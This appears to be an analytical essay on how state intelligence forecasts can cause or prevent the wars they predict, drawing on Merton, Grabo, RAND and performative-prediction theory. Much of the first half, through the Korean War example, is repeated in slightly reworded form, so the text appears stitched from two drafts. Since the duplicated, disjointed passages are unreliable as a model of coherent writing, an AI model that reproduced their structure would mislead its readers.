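# When State Forecasting Systems Cause the Outcomes They Predict

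## What does it mean for a forecast to cause what it predicts?

Intelligence analysts, increasingly with the help of software, study troop movements, satellite images and intercepted messages to estimate how likely a rival state is to attack, arm or retaliate. Leaders act on these estimates, and the rival can often see them doing so. A government that expects an attack may call up its reserves and send troops to the border. The neighbor may conclude that an invasion is coming and strike while it can. Or it may see that it has lost the advantage of surprise and drop a planned attack.

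A forecast is self-fulfilling if the reactions it causes make the predicted event happen or become more likely, and self-defeating if they prevent the event or make it less likely. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip, shows it prominently for that reason, and so gets the click. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it and fills it.

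### Warnings, mobilization and two kinds of first strike

"Forecast" here means any statement, with or without a number, of how likely a future event is. A strategic warning is a forecast of hostile action that reaches leaders early enough for them to act on it. Practitioners have never agreed on one definition of the term. The American intelligence analyst Cynthia Grabo, in *Strategic Warning*, an article for a CIA journal, quoted the official definition of the time, "a notification that enemy-initiated hostilities may be imminent", and thought it misleading, because the best evidence often comes weeks or months ahead, while the enemy is moving troops and supplies, and can thin out in the last days. Grabo (2002) regretted that the term had no single accepted definition, and Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, complained that US agencies still used "warning" inconsistently. Grabo described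 a warning as a hypothesis that nobody can confirm or refute until it is too late.

Mobilization means bringing armed forces to readiness for war. It includes activating reservists, extending terms of service and expanding arms production, according to the US manual on the subject, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Mobilization Planning* (2010). Most of this is hard to hide. Grabo held that states can almost never fully conceal major movements of troops and equipment, although they often conceal the final steps before an attack. So a rival usually sees that a mobilization is under way but has to guess its purpose.

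Pre-emptive and preventive attacks both start from a forecast. According to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, a pre-emptive attacker believes that the enemy is about to attack and would rather strike first than second, while a preventive attacker expects the balance of strength to shift toward the enemy and would rather fight sooner than later. RAND's model case of pre-emption is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, and its classic case of prevention is Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq. In 2002, the US defense secretary asked the Pentagon's general counsel, William Haynes, whether the difference mattered. Haynes answered in *Legal Distinction Between Preemption, Preventive Self-Defense, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* that in ordinary usage the difference was how imminent the threat was.

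Until 2011 the US Department of Defense defined a pre-emptive attack as one launched on "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent". Its definition of preventive war, dropped in 2010, required only a belief that conflict was inevitable and that delay would add to the risk. The stricter standard is more useful to lawyers than to historians, because nobody has incontrovertible evidence of an attack that has not happened yet, and governments strike on what they believe. Even in 1967, according to Grabo, US intelligence had recorded before 1 June that Israel was ready to pre-empt and that there was no indication of Egypt planning to take the initiative. Israel's attack can still count as pre-emptive, because the word describes the attacker's belief, whether or not that belief was right.

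### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and explained it with an invented bank. The Last National Bank is sound, but in 1932 a rumor spreads that it is insolvent. Enough depositors believe the rumor and try to withdraw their money that the bank fails, because no bank can repay everyone at once. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that prompts new behavior, which "makes the originally false conception come true". He thought the result was especially stubborn because the prophet can cite what happened as proof of having been right all along, which he called a "reign of error".

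Merton gave the example of two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and eventually the expectation helps to create the war. He offered this as an illustration, without citing a case to support it. In a footnote, he described the opposite process, in which a prophecy changes behavior so that it fails to come true. He called this a "suicidal prophecy" and set it aside.

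The condition that the first belief be false can be hard to apply. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Michael Biggs (2011) gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd because they think it violent, after which the crowd fights back. There may be no answer to whether the crowd was peaceful beforehand. Biggs instead asks whether the crowd would have gone home if the police had believed otherwise and held back. If so, their belief made the difference, whatever the crowd was "really" like. He also requires that at least some of those involved misread what happened and think the belief simply reflected the facts. This second condition fits many cases but seems too strict for states. A government may know that mobilizing could provoke its neighbor, mobilize anyway, and get the war it feared.

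Merton's own example of a bank run deserves some caution. Biggs reviewed the research on American bank runs and found little evidence that they often caused solvent banks to fail. In the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932 in which Merton set his story, the banks that failed already differed from those that survived. Runs did force sound banks to suspend withdrawals temporarily. On this evidence, the best-known self-fulfilling prophecy in social science is mostly a story about banks that were in trouble anyway, and it would be odd to hold claims about wars to a lower standard.

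### From data to outcome

Call the forecasting state A and its rival B. For A's forecast to bring about or prevent an attack by B, the usual course of events is this:

1. A collects data on B, such as troop movements, arms purchases, speeches and intercepted messages.
2. Analysts or software turn the data into a forecast.
3. A's leaders come to believe the forecast, or some version of it.
4. They act, for example by mobilizing, dispersing aircraft or striking.
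5. B observes the action, or part of it.
6. B responds.
7. The response helps to decide whether the predicted event takes place.

The first four steps are familiar to students of intelligence. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) takes a similar chain from the strategist Thomas Mahnken, which runs from the enemy's action through collection and analysis to the leaders and their decision. The chain ends there because it is used to explain why states are caught by surprise. A forecast becomes self-fulfilling or self-defeating in the steps after step 4.

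The chain often breaks early, and a forecast that nobody acts on cannot work through A's actions. American and British agencies warned their governments of Russia's invasion of Ukraine three months ahead, but Copple writes that Germany and France refused to believe Vladimir Putin was serious, which is a break at step 3. In 1940 the Dutch had an even better source, a senior German counterintelligence officer named Hans Oster who gave them a week's notice of the invasion, but according to Grabo they did not even alert their forces.

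Leaders may strike even when the forecast probability of attack is low. Biggs points out that people act on doubtful beliefs when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose that *a* is the harm to A of striking a neighbor who meant no harm, and *w* is the harm of waiting for a neighbor who did mean to attack. If the probability of attack is *p*, the expected harm is *pw* from waiting and (1 − *p*)*a* from striking, counting only the harm from each mistake. Striking then looks better whenever *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *w*). If being caught unprepared is nine times as bad as attacking needlessly, the threshold is one in ten. A forecast of 15 percent could therefore start a war that, by the same forecast, would probably never have happened. The 15 percent estimate may have been sound, so the case need not involve the false belief that Merton describes. This calculation leaves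 out the political consequences that real leaders also weigh. RAND researchers think those consequences outweighed the military advantage when Israel decided against a pre-emptive strike on Egypt in October 1973.

At step 6, B does not have to share A's view of B. The crowd in Biggs's example never comes to think of itself as violent. It fights because the police are now hitting people, which changes what it gains and loses by staying calm. A state that sees an army massing on its border is in much the same position, even if its plans had been peaceful.

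A forecast can reach B through A's own actions, through publication by A, or through a leak or interception. The economist Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1928 argument Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, worried that an economic forecast published with enough authority would change the economic activity it was about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also describe a later distinction between private predictions, which have no causal power, and public ones, which do. Between states, even a secret forecast can have a large effect if it leads A to send three divisions to the border.

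Leaks are a separate channel because of what B learns from them. Grabo records that commanders have postponed attacks or brought them forward simply because they had reason to think the enemy knew the date, without any mobilization being needed. B also has to interpret each channel differently. Troop movements come without an explanation, while a published forecast comes from a government that chose to publish it and may have had a motive for doing so. An intercepted forecast was never meant for B, which probably makes it more believable, unless B suspects it was planted.

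### A warning, and then a war

Suppose that A's analysts warn of war with B and war follows. At least four things may have happened.

| What happened | Without the warning |
|---|---|
| The warning was right and changed nothing | The same war |
| The warning caused the war | No war |
| The warning changed only the timing, or who struck first | War at another date, or with the other side striking first |
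| The warning was wrong and war came for another reason | The same war |

The Dutch case of 1940 belongs in the top row, as far as anyone can tell. The Soviet attack on Japanese forces in Manchuria in August 1945 probably does too. The Japanese had watched the buildup for seven months and correctly judged that the Soviet Union would be ready at any time after 1 August, and the attack came on the night of the 8th. A Scientific American blog post, *Are predictions of endless war self-fulfilling?*, gives a fictional example of a change in timing. In Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, a mathematician foresees a civil war and keeps quiet about it. The post suggests that if he had published his forecast, one faction might have moved early to win quickly, and the same war would have started sooner. The last row may describe one of the reports before the Korean War. Grabo writes that for at least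 a year, about one report a month had claimed that North Korea would attack on a given date. Another predicted an attack in June 1950, and North Korea attacked that month. If that report was as baseless as the others, it was right by luck. Grabo suspected that North Korean or Soviet agents had planted many of the reports, but admitted that nobody could know.

I have no comparably clean example for the second row, and that is the central difficulty of the subject.

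## What does it mean for a forecast to cause what it predicts?

Intelligence analysts, increasingly with the help of software, study troop movements, satellite images and intercepted messages to estimate how likely a rival state is to attack, arm or retaliate. Leaders act on these estimates, and the rival can often see them doing so. A government that expects an attack may call up its reserves and send troops to the border. The neighbor may conclude that an invasion is coming and strike first. Or it may see that it has lost the advantage of surprise and call off an attack it had planned.

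A forecast is self-fulfilling if the reactions it causes make the predicted event happen or make it more likely. It is self-defeating if those reactions prevent the event or make it less likely. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip, shows it prominently for that reason, and so gets the click. A traffic forecast is self-defeating when it predicts an empty road and drivers respond by filling it.

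### Warnings, mobilization and two kinds of first strike

A forecast here is any statement of how likely a future event is, whether or not it includes a number. Strategic warning is narrower. It is a forecast of hostile action that reaches leaders early enough for them to act on it. In *Strategic Warning*, an article for a CIA journal, the American intelligence analyst Cynthia Grabo quoted the then-official definition, "a notification that enemy-initiated hostilities may be imminent". She thought it misleading because the best evidence often comes weeks or months ahead, while the enemy is moving troops and supplies, and can thin out in the last days. Grabo (2002) regretted that the term had no single accepted definition, and two decades later Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, still found US agencies using "warning" inconsistently. Grabo described a warning as a hypothesis that nobody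 can confirm or refute until it is too late, which is more useful than most of the official definitions.

Mobilization means bringing armed forces to readiness for war. Under the US manual *Joint Mobilization Planning* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2010), it includes activating reservists, extending terms of service and expanding arms production. Almost all of this is hard to hide. Grabo held that states can almost never fully conceal major movements of troops and equipment, although they often conceal the final steps before an attack. So a rival usually sees that a mobilization is under way but has to guess its purpose.

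RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes two kinds of attack that start from a forecast. A pre-emptive attacker believes the enemy is about to attack and wants to strike first, while a preventive attacker expects the balance of strength to shift toward the enemy and wants to fight before it does. RAND's model case of pre-emption is Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt, and its classic case of prevention is Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq. In 2002 the US defense secretary asked whether the difference mattered. The Pentagon's general counsel, William Haynes, answered in *Legal Distinction Between Preemption, Preventive Self-Defense, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2002) that in ordinary usage the difference was how imminent the threat was.

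Until 2011 the US Department of Defense defined a pre-emptive attack as one launched on "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent". Its definition of preventive war, dropped in 2010, required only a belief that conflict was inevitable and that delay would add to the risk. The stricter wording suits lawyers better than historians, because nobody has incontrovertible evidence of an attack that has not happened yet, and governments strike based on what they believe. According to Grabo, US intelligence had gone on record before 1 June 1967 that Israel was ready to pre-empt and that nothing indicated an Egyptian plan to take the initiative. Israel's attack can still count as pre-emptive, because the word describes the attacker's belief, whether or not that belief was right.

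### Merton's bank

The American sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his invented example, the Last National Bank is sound, but in 1932 a rumor spreads that it is insolvent. So many depositors believe the rumor and queue for their money that the bank fails within days, because no bank can repay everyone at once. In Merton's account, the process begins with "a false definition of the situation", which prompts new behavior that "makes the originally false conception come true". He thought the resulting "reign of error" especially stubborn because the prophet can point to what happened as proof of having been right all along.

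In one of Merton's examples, two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war eventually helps to create it. Merton offered this as an illustration and cited no historical case. In a footnote, he set aside the opposite process, the "suicidal prophecy," which changes behavior in a way that keeps it from coming true.

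Requiring the first belief to be false causes problems. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Michael Biggs (2011) gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. Whether the crowd was peaceful beforehand may have no answer, so Biggs asks instead whether it would have gone home if the police had held back. If so, the police's belief made the difference, whatever the crowd was really like. Biggs also requires that at least some of those involved mistake the belief for a simple reflection of the facts. That requirement fits many cases but seems too strict for states. A government may know that mobilizing could provoke its neighbor, do it anyway, and bring about the war it feared.

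The evidence for Merton's bank run, the best-known self-fulfilling prophecy in social science, is limited. Biggs reviewed the research on American bank runs and found scant evidence that they often caused solvent banks to fail. In the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932 in which Merton set his story, the banks that failed already differed from those that survived, and the data suggest they were largely in trouble anyway. Runs did push sound banks into temporarily suspending withdrawals. Claims about wars should be held to at least the same standard of evidence.

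### From data to outcome

Call the forecasting state A and its rival B. For A's forecast to bring about or prevent an attack by B, the usual course of events is this:

1. A collects data on B, such as troop movements, arms purchases, speeches and intercepted messages.
2. Analysts or software turn the data into a forecast.
3. A's leaders come to believe the forecast, or some version of it.
4. They act, for example by mobilizing, dispersing aircraft or striking.
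5. B observes the action, or part of it.
6. B responds.
7. The response helps to decide whether the predicted event takes place.

Intelligence scholars know the early steps well. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) borrows a similar chain from the strategist Thomas Mahnken, which runs from the enemy's action through collection and analysis to the leaders' decision. The chain stops there because Copple's subject is surprise, but a forecast becomes self-fulfilling or self-defeating in the steps after the decision.

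A forecast that nobody acts on cannot work through A's actions, and governments often do not act on the warnings they receive. American and British agencies warned their governments of Russia's invasion of Ukraine three months ahead, but Copple writes that Germany and France refused to believe Vladimir Putin was serious. In 1940 Hans Oster, the deputy chief of German counterintelligence, gave the Dutch a week's notice of the German invasion, but according to Grabo they did not even alert their forces.

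Leaders may act on a forecast even if it rates an attack as unlikely. Biggs points out that people act on doubtful beliefs when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose that A loses *a* by striking a neighbor who meant no harm, and *w* by waiting for a neighbor who did mean to attack. If the probability of attack is *p*, the expected loss is *pw* from waiting and (1 − *p*)*a* from striking, counting only the loss from each mistake. Striking then has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *w*). If waiting wrongly is nine times as bad as attacking needlessly, the threshold is one in ten. A forecast of 15 percent could then start a war that, by the same forecast, would probably never have happened. The estimate of 15 percent may have been perfectly good, so the war would not require the false belief that Merton describes. Real leaders also weigh political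 consequences, which RAND judges outweighed a considerable military advantage when Israel decided against a pre-emptive strike on Egypt in October 1973.

B can respond without sharing A's view of it. The crowd in Biggs's example fights because the police are now hitting people, which changes what it gains and loses by staying calm. It never comes to think of itself as violent. A state that sees an army massing on its border is in much the same position, even if its plans were peaceful the day before.

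A forecast can reach B through A's actions, through publication, or through a leak or an interception. The economist Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1928 argument Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, worried that publishing an economic forecast with enough authority would change the economic activity it was about. They also describe a distinction that economists drew in the 1950s between private predictions, which have no causal power, and public ones, which can have it. Between states, even a secret forecast can have a large effect if it leads A's leaders to send three divisions to the border.

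Leaks can matter even when A does nothing visible. Grabo records that commanders have postponed attacks, or brought them forward, just because they had reason to think the enemy knew the date. How B interprets the information also depends on the channel. Troop movements come without an explanation, and a published forecast comes from a government that may have had its own reasons for publishing. Unless B suspects a plant, an intercepted forecast is probably more believable, because A's leaders never intended B to read it.

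### A warning, and then a war

Suppose that A's analysts warn of war with B and war follows. At least four things may have happened.

| What happened | What would have happened without the warning |
|---|---|
| The warning was right and changed nothing | The same war |
| The warning caused the war | No war |
| The warning changed only the timing, or who struck first | War at another date, or with the other side striking first |
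| The warning was wrong and war came for another reason | The same war |

The Dutch case of 1940 looks like a correct warning that changed nothing, and the same is probably true of the Soviet attack on Japanese forces in Manchuria in August 1945. The Japanese had watched the buildup for seven months and correctly judged that the Soviet Union would be ready at any time after 1 August. The attack came on the night of the 8th. A forecast could also change the timing of an event. *Are predictions of endless war self-fulfilling?*, an opinion post in Scientific American, gives a fictional example from Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which a mathematician foresees a civil war and keeps quiet about it. According to the post, if he had published his forecast, one faction might have moved early in the hope of a quick victory, and the fighting would just have started sooner.

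One warning of the Korean War may have come true by coincidence. Grabo writes that for at least a year, about one report a month had claimed that North Korea would attack on a given date. Another predicted an attack in June 1950, and North Korea attacked that month. If that report was as baseless as the others, it was right by luck. Grabo suspected that North Korean or Soviet agents had planted most of the reports, but admitted that nobody could know.

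A clear example of a warning that caused a war is much harder to find, partly because the evidence looks nearly the same whether B attacked out of aggression or because A panicked. In both cases, A's analysts expected an attack and B attacked. A's leaders will take this as proof of their foresight, just as Merton's prophet does. B's leaders have their own reasons to slant the story, since, as Biggs notes, a politician who provokes another state gains only if the public believes that the other side started it.

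To tell them apart, a historian has to know what B would have done if A's leaders had believed something else. Medical researchers can answer that sort of question about a painkiller by giving some patients a placebo, but nobody can rerun a crisis. The best evidence would be B's own plans from before it saw A's move, if B wrote them down and later opened its archives. Even long afterward, the causes can remain uncertain. Grabo believed that China's late entry into the Korean War in 1950 had more to do with military causes than political ones, but added that she could not prove it and that nobody could prove her opponents wrong. The timing of an attack is also hard to interpret. She cites a study of 162 planned attacks, of which about 44 percent started late and 5 percent early. Weather and administrative problems were the most common reasons for delay, so an attack can easily miss its predicted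 date even if no warning affected it.

Self-defeating forecasts are even harder to recognize. If A prepares and B gives up its plan, the files contain a warning of an attack that never came, which looks like a mistake. Oster's correct reports also looked like false alarms, although the Dutch were not reacting to him, because Hitler is said to have postponed the western offensive 29 times, often at the last minute. Houghton (2009), in *The Role of Self-Fulfilling and Self-Negating Prophecies in International Relations*, noted that few scholars had studied such effects empirically. His own cases are academic theories, such as the idea that democracies do not fight each other, and not intelligence warnings. The claim that a warning can cause a war rests on theory and on readings of single cases, and nobody knows how often it happens.

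### When the target is a rival state

Merton contrasted his bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit astronomers cannot alter by predicting it. A rival state differs from the comet even more than the bank does, because the rival has forecasters of its own. Warning staffs keep what Grabo calls indicator lists, which set out the steps an adversary should or may take before going to war, such as calling up reservists. When A calls up reservists as a precaution, B sees a step on its list and takes precautions of its own, which A then receives as new data. After a few rounds it may be impossible to say whose forecast came first.

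B can also hide or bluff. Copple recounts that before attacking Israel in 1973, Egypt held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal until Israeli analysts came to expect a surge of troops there. About a week before the war, Egypt called up four divisions of reservists, supposedly for the exercise, then publicly announced that it had released 20,000 of them. Israel began a partial call-up only on the morning of the attack. Conversely, Grabo observes that a state that wants a war without the blame may harass its neighbor until the neighbor strikes first. Such a state would welcome A forecasting an attack and acting on it.

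Waiting to see whether the forecast was right is much more dangerous for A than for a traffic service, because B may strike. A cannot avoid the problem by preparing quietly, because mobilization is so visible. The two standard views of such crises differ on what visible preparations do. In the spiral model they frighten a defensive rival into hostility, while in the deterrence model they restrain a rival that would otherwise attack. A more basic problem is that if every forecast A's leaders act on changes what B does, A needs a forecast that is still accurate after everyone has reacted to it. Such a forecast, which mathematicians would call a fixed point, may not always exist.

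## Can a forecast be correct if it changes the outcome?

According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Oskar Morgenstern held that the reaction to a published forecast would always make it wrong. If the forecaster adjusts for the reaction in advance, people will react to the adjusted figure, which will then need adjusting too. Morgenstern illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes, who plans to escape Moriarty by taking the train to Dover. Moriarty will expect this and wait at the terminus, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But a clever Moriarty will expect that too, so Holmes should stay on to Dover.

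Two 1954 papers proposed a solution. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied the price of a commodity, which depends partly on what suppliers expect it to be. Herbert Simon studied elections, where a published poll can draw voters toward the leader or the underdog. In *Reflexive Prediction*, a later reply to a critic, Grunberg and Modigliani attributed the belief that correct public forecasts are impossible to the endless adjusting of a forecast for its own effects. They asked instead whether some forecast would equal the outcome it caused.

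A poll can influence the vote and still be correct. Let *p* be the published share of the vote and *R*(*p*) the share that the candidate wins after everyone has read the poll. The forecast is self-consistent if *R*(*p*) = *p*. A forecast of 0 percent is either right or too low, and a forecast of 100 percent is either right or too high. If the vote changes gradually, without jumps, as the published figure rises from 0 to 100, the error must be zero at some point, and the forecast at that point is self-consistent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to drawing a line from the left side of a square to the right side, which is impossible without touching the diagonal or lifting the pencil. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to several quantities at once.

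This shows that a self-consistent forecast exists, but not what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster may never find the right number, because that requires knowing the whole reaction function *R*, including how far people will believe the forecast. Existence is also less certain when the forecaster uses data. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in well-behaved model economies, unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

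The assumption of gradual change is the most problematic one for governments. An election result can shift in tiny steps because millions of people vote, but a cabinet makes a single decision about whether to mobilize, so the outcome can change abruptly.

### A state that mobilizes at 30 percent

Suppose state A mobilizes whenever its forecasters put the chance of an attack by state B at 0.3 or more. This rule makes sense if being caught unprepared is a little over twice as bad as mobilizing for nothing, and if mobilizing doesn't affect the chance of attack. But mobilizing might provoke B, raising the chance of attack from 0.1 to 0.6, or deter B, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

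| Forecast | What A does | Chance of attack if mobilizing provokes | Chance of attack if mobilizing deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Stays put | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Mobilizes | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | Mobilizes | 0.6 | 0.1 |

If mobilizing provokes B, 0.1 and 0.6 are both correct forecasts of the chance that B attacks. If forecasters say 0.1, the state keeps its army in its barracks, and B attacks one time in ten. If they say 0.6, the state sends its army to the border, and B attacks six times in ten. Forecasters who always say 0.1 and forecasters who always say 0.6 are both perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as they predict. Over ten such crises, however, the second group would see about five more wars than the first. Studying B more closely will not settle which forecast to give, because B's behavior depends on the forecast.

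When a forecast has several self-consistent values, an accident of procedure may determine which one the system reaches. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a post about AI systems that only answer questions, argues that the result depends on where the system starts and how it searches. Suppose that A's software replaces its forecast with the attack rate from the last period. If it starts below 0.3, it goes to 0.1 and stays there, and if it starts at 0.3 or above, it goes to 0.6.

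Whether a forecast is correct also depends on whether people believe it. If A's leaders ignore a forecast of 0.6, they do not mobilize, the chance of attack stays at 0.1, and the forecast is wrong. Palacio-Vera reaches a similar conclusion in a model with two kinds of people. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a busy road. When everyone is a tracker, the main obstacle to a correct public forecast is that people may not believe the forecaster.

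If mobilizing deters B, no single number is correct. A forecast of 0.3 or more leads A to mobilize, which cuts the chance of attack to 0.1, while a lower forecast keeps A at home, where the chance is 0.5. Software that keeps adjusting to the latest attack rate will alternate between 0.5 and 0.1, and A will stand down in exactly the periods when an attack is most likely. A conditional forecast ("0.5 if you stay put, 0.1 if you mobilize") would be correct whatever A did, but it doesn't give a single probability of attack.

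If A's response is graded, there is again a single correct forecast. Suppose that A mobilizes a share of its forces equal to the forecast, *p*, and that the deterrent effect grows in proportion. The chance of attack is then 0.5 − 0.4*p*, and the forecast matches that chance at 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36. Morgenstern's endless adjusting is harmless here because each adjustment brings the forecast closer to that number. A forecaster who starts at 0.5 goes to 0.3, then 0.38, then 0.35, then 0.36.

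Adjusting to experience can also lead a forecaster away from the correct forecast. Suppose instead that A begins to mobilize at a forecast of 0.2 and is fully mobilized at 0.4. A forecast of 0.3 is now self-consistent, since A mobilizes half its forces and the chance of attack is 0.3. But a forecaster who starts at 0.31 moves to 0.28, 0.34, 0.22 and 0.46, and then swings between 0.1 and 0.5, as under the threshold rule. Both versions also assume that mobilizing half the army deters half as well as mobilizing all of it, which is a strong assumption.

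### Predictors that learn from their own effects

Forecasting software usually has to learn from data, and the data change when people act on the forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) turned this problem into a branch of machine-learning theory. Its distribution map, *D*(θ), gives the pattern of circumstances and outcomes that results from using a predictor with adjustable parameters θ. In the deterrence example the map is simple, since any forecast below 0.3 leads to attacks half the time and any other forecast leads to attacks a tenth of the time.

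A loss function measures how bad each error is, for example by squaring it. The performative risk of a predictor is its average loss on the data that its own use brings about. The authors then distinguish two things that a forecaster might want:

- A *performatively stable* predictor is one that no other predictor could beat on the data which the stable predictor brings about. Retraining it on those data returns the same predictor, so it is a fixed point.
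- A *performatively optimal* predictor has the lowest performative risk of all, with each predictor judged on its own data.

A forecast can match the probability it produces without having the smallest average error. Suppose a coin comes up heads with probability 0.7 plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds one half. A forecast of about 0.72 is stable, since it equals the probability it produces. But a forecast of 0.75 has the smallest average squared error, even though the coin then comes up heads only 72.5 percent of the time. Exaggerating reduces the error because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

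In the deterrence example, A's forecasters minimize their average squared error by forecasting exactly 0.3. That is the lowest forecast that gets the army moving, and it is three times the chance of attack once the army has moved. Forecasters who want the smallest error therefore have a reason to mislead the leaders.

The main theorem uses three quantities to give conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a stable predictor. Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can shift when the predictor changes by one unit. The shift is measured by the "earth mover's distance", the work it would take to turn one distribution into the other if both were piles of earth. Strong convexity, γ, is how sharply the loss curves upward on either side of the best predictor. If the loss is nearly flat there, a small disturbance can move its lowest point a long way. Smoothness, β, limits how fast the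 slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change.

Retraining converges to a unique stable predictor if ε is less than γ/β. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ, so if that ratio is 0.4, five rounds reduce the distance to about a hundredth of what it was. For squared error on a single number, γ and β are equal, and the condition is that the outcome moves by less than the forecast does. The first graded response above met this condition. A mobilized in proportion to the forecast, so each change in the forecast moved the chance of attack by 0.4 times as much, and the forecast settled. In the second, A did all its mobilizing as the forecast rose from 0.2 to 0.4, which made the factor 2, and the forecast did not settle. With a sharp threshold, no finite factor bounds the change in the outcome, so the condition cannot be met.

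*Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three conditions is not met. When all three hold and the loss does not change too fast with the data, stable and optimal predictors lie close together, and weaker reactions bring them closer. The paper also tests retraining on a credit-scoring simulator that starts with real loan records and uses a formula for applicants' reactions. Neural networks do not generally meet the convexity condition, but *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that retraining can converge without it under a different assumption about how the data react.

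### Why the guarantees do not carry over to states

These theorems concern predictors that face many similar cases, such as borrowers or patients. With limited data, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues' guarantee requires new observations after each retraining, and the number required grows exponentially with the number of features describing a case. Later work has reduced the requirements, but not to a level a government could meet. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give the example of a social media platform that gathers hundreds of thousands of data points a day and can release a new model a few dozen times a year. They also prove that, in the worst case and for high accuracy, any method needs roughly as many releases as the predictor has parameters. A state may have only a handful of serious crises with a given rival in a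 generation. Its forecasting problem is more like the one from 1954, with one public number and one outcome, than like credit scoring.

Reactions between states are also unlikely to be small and smooth. The same paper calls the usual restrictions on how far predictions influence outcomes "patently false in practice", because people often act when a forecast crosses a threshold. Doctors treat patients above a certain risk. Public schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and the actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff. Mobilization plans and alert levels seem to change states' behavior at least as abruptly.

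Forecasters can handle jumps in the outcome by randomizing. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that this always allows valid forecasts, however abruptly outcomes respond. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) extended the idea to predictors in general. They showed that picking at random among the versions a suitable learning method has produced over time gives a mixture that is stable on average. In the deterrence example, A's forecasters could toss a coin to choose between forecasts of 0.30 and 0.29. A would mobilize half the time, B would attack 30 percent of the time on average, and the average forecast would be within half a percentage point of that rate.

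Randomizing the forecast this way is mathematically sound but a poor way to run a warning service. B attacks a tenth of the time after a forecast of 0.30 and half the time after a forecast of 0.29, so the forecasts are only correct for someone who treats the two numbers as the same. A's army treats them differently, going to the border after one but not the other, so in effect the coin decides whether the country mobilizes. Holmes could also use a coin to choose his station, but he would know he was doing so, while A might not know that a coin had made its decision.

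The theory allows for people who react in their own interest, such as loan applicants who change their files to suit a bank's scoring rule. But it assumes that they react to the current rule, and that the same rule produces the same reaction whenever the bank uses it. A rival state can also shape what forecasters will expect later, as Egypt's yearly military exercises before the 1973 war did with Israeli analysts. Farina and Perdomo's result on randomizing also covers outcomes that depend on the whole history of past predictors, which helps in principle. But their guarantee covers only averages over many rounds, and a good average may matter little to a state that suffers one successful surprise attack.

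A's forecasters could give up on general guarantees and just try to learn how B reacts to their forecasts. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, studied when past records can reveal this. They generally cannot if the software always gives the same forecast in the same circumstances. If it forecasts 0.6 every time B's divisions mass on the border, the record of wars that followed does not show how much the divisions contributed and how much the forecast did. Some random variation in the forecasts makes the two effects separable, and under certain conditions so does a coarse scale of possible forecasts. Either way, someone must have recorded the forecasts alongside the outcomes. Warning agencies could keep such records, but it is hard to imagine them deliberately varying a war warning to learn from the result.

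### When the rival is forecasting too

If B has forecasters as well as A, each side's forecasts affect the data the other learns from. Suppose each state's chance of attacking is 0.05 plus *c* times its own forecast of being attacked, because fear of attack is a reason to strike first. If both sides forecast accurately, both forecasts equal 0.05/(1 − *c*). When *c* is 0.5, each side correctly expects an attack with probability 0.1. When *c* is 0.9, that probability is 0.5, although each side would attack with a probability of only 0.05 if it did not fear the other. Once *c* reaches 0.95, the only self-consistent forecast is certain war.

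This is a toy model, but researchers have studied the general problem. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) uses coefficients much like *c* to measure how strongly each forecaster's choice of predictor disturbs every other's. In *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022) show that if reactions to the forecasts are smooth and moderate enough, several forecasters who keep retraining will settle on a stable equilibrium, in which nobody gains by refitting to the current data. They contrast this with a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing predictors, even after allowing for the effect on the data. A Nash equilibrium requires more foresight from each forecaster, and efficient methods for finding one work only for a narrower class of games.

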